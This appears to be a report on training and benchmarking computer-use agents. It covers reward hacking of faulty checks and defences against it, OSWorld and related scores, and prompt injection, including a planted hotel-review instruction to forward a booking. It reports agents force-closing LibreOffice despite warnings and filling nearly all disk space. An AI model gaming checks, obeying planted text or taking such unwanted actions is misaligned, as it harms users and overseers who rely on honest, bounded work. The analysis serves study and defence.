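If $d$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.1, a penalty of 0.66 is enough. If the detector catches only 20 percent of cases, the penalty has to exceed 4.6, and false alarms would then reduce the average reward for honest attempts to less than 0.08. An agent that did nothing could receive 0.3 if the check passed its failures at the usual rate and the detector never flagged it. Heavy penalties with a poor detector can therefore teach an agent not to try, and the judge models tested in 2025 were poor at detecting side effects.

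Hiding the check stops the agent from reading or altering it. But the updates still reinforce whatever earns reward, so the agent can discover a weakness by trial and error. Varying the check addresses this more directly. If training picks at random among three checks and a shortcut passes only one of them, the shortcut earns 0.33 on average, less than the honest strategy's 0.54. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from the arithmetic experiments, where the model did not exploit a false pass that occurred only half the time.

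Repairing known weaknesses also reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. In another study in the survey, retraining a judge on examples that had fooled it cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A further search still found new inputs that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31 percent of the time. For tool-using agents, strengthening the checking programs reduced exploitation from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering task success.

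Developers can also require several checks to agree. With two independent checks like the one in the example, $f$ falls from 0.3 to 0.09 and $m$ rises from 0.1 to 0.19, so the gap grows from 0.6 to 0.72. A third check reduces the gap slightly, to 0.70, because more good work fails at least one check. Real judges are far from independent. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading judge models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A shortcut that fools all the judges still earns the full reward. Rosset and colleagues can run the later stages of their verifier several times and take the majority verdict, which reduces random variation but not the mistakes that every run makes.

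### Human review and stopping early

People can look for gaming by reviewing the highest-scoring attempts. If they review 50 passes from each update, a shortcut that accounts for 5 percent of passes will appear in the sample 92 percent of the time. At half a percent, the chance falls to 22 percent, although later samples give more chances to find it. At five minutes per attempt, reviewing 50 attempts for each of 1,000 updates would take about 4,200 hours, or two working years. Reviewing only the attempts on which two checks disagree takes much less time but misses attempts that both checks get wrong.

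The arithmetic experiments suggest how much reliable review is needed. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with an accurate one at regular intervals. When they did this on every tenth step, learning that would have plateaued early was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took an accurate check on every second step, which for the main Qwen-CUA run would mean accurately checking about a million attempts. In most cases the model also kept producing whatever triggered the false pass, but learned to combine it with correct work.

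Stopping training early limits the damage when real performance starts to fall while the reward keeps rising. The right time to stop varies a lot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the reward and real accuracy diverged near step 450, while in another, models settled on worthless answers within about 170 steps. Developers can return to an earlier saved version and fix the check before continuing, but they need a separate, more accurate test to know when to stop. If the held-out tasks use the same faulty check as the training tasks, the score will keep rising as the agent gets worse.

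## How trained agents perform on longer and unfamiliar work

Developers need a separate test to tell whether a rising reward reflects real skill, and for desktop work most teams use OSWorld. In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that people completed 72.36 percent of its tasks and the best agent completed 12.24 percent. By August 2026, the best agent working only through the screen completed 86.0 percent.

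### Short desktop tasks

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored the 86.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results. A result counts as official only if the OSWorld team runs the agent itself or receives recordings of the attempts from an institution it trusts.

The agents in the table below saw only screenshots and had up to 100 steps per task. They had no separate channel for running code and no accessibility tree, the text description of on-screen elements that screen readers use.

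| Date of result | Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, 35 billion parameters | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

An agent framework that could also run code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, reached 90.2 percent in July 2026. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9 percent of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 percent with 50 and 62.9 percent with 100.

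Small differences near the top mean little. Fable 5 beat Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about nine tasks, but each was tested only once. Holo3's scores across two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

The table also can't show how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning, because the finished models it compares differ in size, data and demonstrations too. In the training runs described earlier that reported scores before and after reinforcement learning, scores rose by about 2 to 14 points, while the best score in this table rose by almost 45 points in a year.

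The comparison with people is also rough, because the human figure dates from 2024 and the later repair made many of the checkers more tolerant, so people might now score higher too. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, an Italian trade article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human figure in March 2026, with 75.0 percent. It also relays criticisms from the research group Epoch AI that most of the tasks need fewer than ten steps, about 15 percent can be done from a command line alone, another 30 percent allow shortcuts with a script, and 10 percent depend on web data that changes.

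Epoch AI concludes that a near-perfect score would show that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Agents now largely have this useful ability.

Some of the remaining failures are scoring errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the checker had rejected good work. If the same share applied to Fable 5, scoring errors would account for about 2 points of its 14-point failure rate. The audit looked only at failures, so it doesn't estimate how many passes were wrong. Among the real failures, poor planning and a lack of checking were more common than misplaced clicks.

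Scoring intermediate steps is another way to get more information from short tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses judge models to decide whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7 percent on this test, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld. The drop is surprising because partial credit usually raises a score. The agent may sometimes reach the right final state while skipping an expected subgoal, or the judge models may be stricter than OSWorld's checkers.

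### Workflows that take a person an hour or more

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. The median task in OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

One of its 108 tasks is to submit an expense claim. The agent reads the company's rules, collects receipts from email, matches them to bank charges and finds the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency in the evidence and ask the user about it before submitting.

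Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, which programs test against the computer's final state. Judge models determine 11.5 percent of the total score, assessing things like whether an email suits its context. Epoch AI describes the two ways of adding up the results: *binary completion*, the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and *partial score*, the average share of checkpoints passed per task.

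At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 percent. It completed 83.5 percent of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified.

The two scores are related by

$$\text{partial} = b + (1-b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the share of tasks finished in full and $u$ is the average credit on the rest. For Opus 4.8, $u$ is $(54.8-20.6)/79.4$, or about 43 percent. GPT-5.5 finished only 13.0 percent of the tasks, but its $u$ was almost the same, at 42 percent. The two models got about equally far on the work they left unfinished, and Opus was better at finishing.

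Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it completed in full. GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task and $196 per completed one. About a fifth of Opus 4.8's results and an eighth of GPT-5.5's were complete, and with 27 things to check, it could take a user a while to find out which ones.

The share of tasks that agents completed fell steeply as the tasks got longer. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished any task that takes more than 163 minutes.

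Agents also struggled with many shorter tasks. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, 44 percent were hard for agents, meaning that five models averaged less than 30 percent of the credit, and only 11 percent were easy. On a mock travel site, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person can follow it and close it, but it moves while an agent is thinking, so the agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot.

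In another task, the agent fills in purchase orders while colleagues send messages that change the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents often kept following the old rules. The agents that the benchmark's developers analysed spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them, so early mistakes tended to go uncorrected.

Agents also worked in ways that a user might not have wanted. The developers reviewed 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and in about a third of the tasks the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by using the browser's programming functions. One agent repeatedly force-closed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway. Checkpoints that test only the final state allow such methods by design,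 so an agent can complete a task in a way the user would have objected to.

### Later scores and their settings

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra. This is a partial score, so the right comparison is with 54.8 percent, not the 20.6 percent from June. It also comes from the benchmark's August release and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI ran the test itself and reported the best result at any level of reasoning effort. Its announcement doesn't give a binary score.

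OpenAI reports that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response delays, compared with 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that Astra often works "at superhuman speed". Forty minutes is less than half of the 1.6 hours a skilled person needs for the median task, but the person is expected to finish the task and the agent may not.

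A few later results include both scores. The company Steel keeps a public leaderboard that lists who ran each test and how. The last column of the table is $u$, calculated with the formula above.

| Agent | Who ran the test | Finished in full | Partial score | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
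| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |

Agents improved over the summer in both partial score and tasks finished, but the two measures can rank agents differently. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks, so a buyer who wants finished work might choose a different agent from one who plans to complete the work by hand. Simular and Snorkel AI both helped create the benchmark, so even those results aren't fully independent of it.

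Claude Opus 5's scores show how much the settings matter. Its partial score was 68.3 percent in Snorkel AI's run, 70.2 percent in the benchmark team's run on the offline tasks, and 70.6 percent in Anthropic's. According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic later reported 75.4 percent, apparently with the modified tasks and grading it used for Fable 5.1. Opus 5 finished 31.4 percent of tasks in full in Snorkel's run and 39.6 percent in Anthropic's later one. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points on the offline tasks, much less than the 7 points between Opus 5's lowest and highest partial scores.

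The step limit can affect results even more. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports partial scores of 46.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 20.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 with 150 steps. With 500 steps they are nearly tied, at 49.5 and 49.1 percent. GPT-5.5 issued several actions per step in these tests and Opus 4.7 only one, so Opus 4.7 could do far less within the shorter limit.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) warns, in discussing Google's own tests, that computer-use scores are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. Most OSWorld 2.0 results since June come from the agents' developers. When Yutori last updated its page in September, the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June.

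The newest scores use yet another version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these partial scores on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1:

| Model | Partial score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Fable 5.1 scored 5.6 points higher here than in its developer's tests on version 2.0, and Astra scored 6.9 points higher. So part of the apparent progress since September comes from the new version or its settings. On the same version, Fable 5.2 scored 5.8 points higher than Fable 5.1.

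Anthropic's comparison doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. The other Gemini 4 result is Google's reported score of 69.2 percent for Gemini 4 Argon on the offline tasks in version 2.0, the best of three runs.

Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3 percent is consistent with very different completion rates. If it earned 62 percent of the credit on its unfinished tasks, as Fable 5.1 did, it finished about 72 percent of all tasks. If it earned 80 percent, it finished only about 47 percent. The difference matters a great deal to an employer deciding whether to check every expense claim.

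### Macs, live websites and other software

OSWorld and its successors run on Linux, as do most of the training environments described earlier. MacAgentBench tests agents on 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications, and a program checks the final state of the machine. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 58.4 percent when they worked only through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Opus 4.6 completed 73.7 percent inside OpenClaw, which adds a command line, scripting and a library of ready-made instructions for common chores.

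Most of that advantage came from the ready-made instructions. On tasks that matched one of them, OpenClaw with Claude succeeded 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for a plain screenshot agent. On tasks without a match, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse in OpenClaw than with the screen alone.

The Mac results also show how reliable the agent is over repeated attempts, which single-run scores don't. When the best system tried each task four times, it succeeded at least once on 85.2 percent of the tasks and all four times on 58.6 percent. If every task had the same 73.7 percent chance of success, those figures would be 99.5 and 29.5 percent, so the agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It failed every attempt on about 15 percent of the tasks and succeeded on only some attempts on about 27 percent. For tasks in this last group, a user who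 sees the agent succeed once can't count on it succeeding again.

These scores don't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar operating system, because the tasks themselves also differ from OSWorld's. Nearly 60 percent of them combine graphical work with commands.

Live websites are a stricter test of whether sandbox training carries over. The clearest evidence is still Microsoft's experiment with its twelve practice sites, where most of the gain didn't transfer to live-web tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra, together with updated software, completes website tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as Sol did, but this measures speed rather than success.

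A benchmark can cover many applications without testing unfamiliar work. The Qwen team built practice software with Gym-Anything's method and then tested its agent on Gym-Anything. Even if no task appears in both sets, the agent may have learned how such environments usually start, where they store data and what their tasks usually require. The overlap between *CUA-Gym* and OSWorld raises the same doubt.

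OS-Omni, a benchmark from November 2026, covers six platforms, including Windows, iPhones and Android. Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents still perform much worse than people on its long workflows.

### Instructions planted on the screen

Outside a sandbox, an agent also reads text written by strangers, some of whom may try to control it by planting instructions in that text, which is called *prompt injection*. For example, a hotel review could contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the user's booking confirmation to a certain address. The planted instruction competes with the user's goal, and the agent receives both as text.

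A test of resistance to planted instructions needs to measure both the share of users' tasks that the agent completes and the share of planted instructions that it carries out. An agent that refuses to do anything would score perfectly on the second measure. A clumsy agent can also look safe because it may try to follow a planted instruction and fail. Such an agent would become more dangerous as its abilities improved.

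An agent that obeys only 1 percent of planted instructions still has about a 63 percent chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of obeying at least one if it meets 100 of them, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who can see which wording worked would have a higher chance of success.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was more robust than any earlier Claude model on an outside test of prompt injection, but that doesn't mean it can safely manage a mailbox unsupervised. Training in a sandbox won't teach this resistance unless developers put hostile text in the sandbox. The usual check of the final state would also miss a leaked booking confirmation unless developers had designed it to detect one.

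### Paid work judged by people

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses people instead of automatic checks to judge agents' work on projects that freelancers had already completed. It describes 240 such projects, collected from 358 people on Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Scoring uses 230 of the projects, which are kept private. The judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

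In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3 percent of the projects, or about 95. Claude Opus 5.5 met it on 21.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra on 20.8 percent and Fable 5.1 on 17.9 percent.

These projects include video, audio, 3D models and engineering drawings. An agent can write a program that produces the finished file instead of opening an application and working through the screen. The index therefore measures something quite different from skill with a mouse and keyboard, and its results differ from those on OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the index but beat it by only 2.1 points on OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on OSWorld 2.1 but behind it on the index.

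Human judges can recognise a poor video or an ugly logo without a written rule against it, which avoids much of the trouble with checkers. But they judge what a reasonable client would accept, and the actual client might disagree. Each project comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, and the index excludes work that needs direct contact with the client. An agent can therefore do well on the index without having to find out what someone meant by a request such as "a flight under $400".
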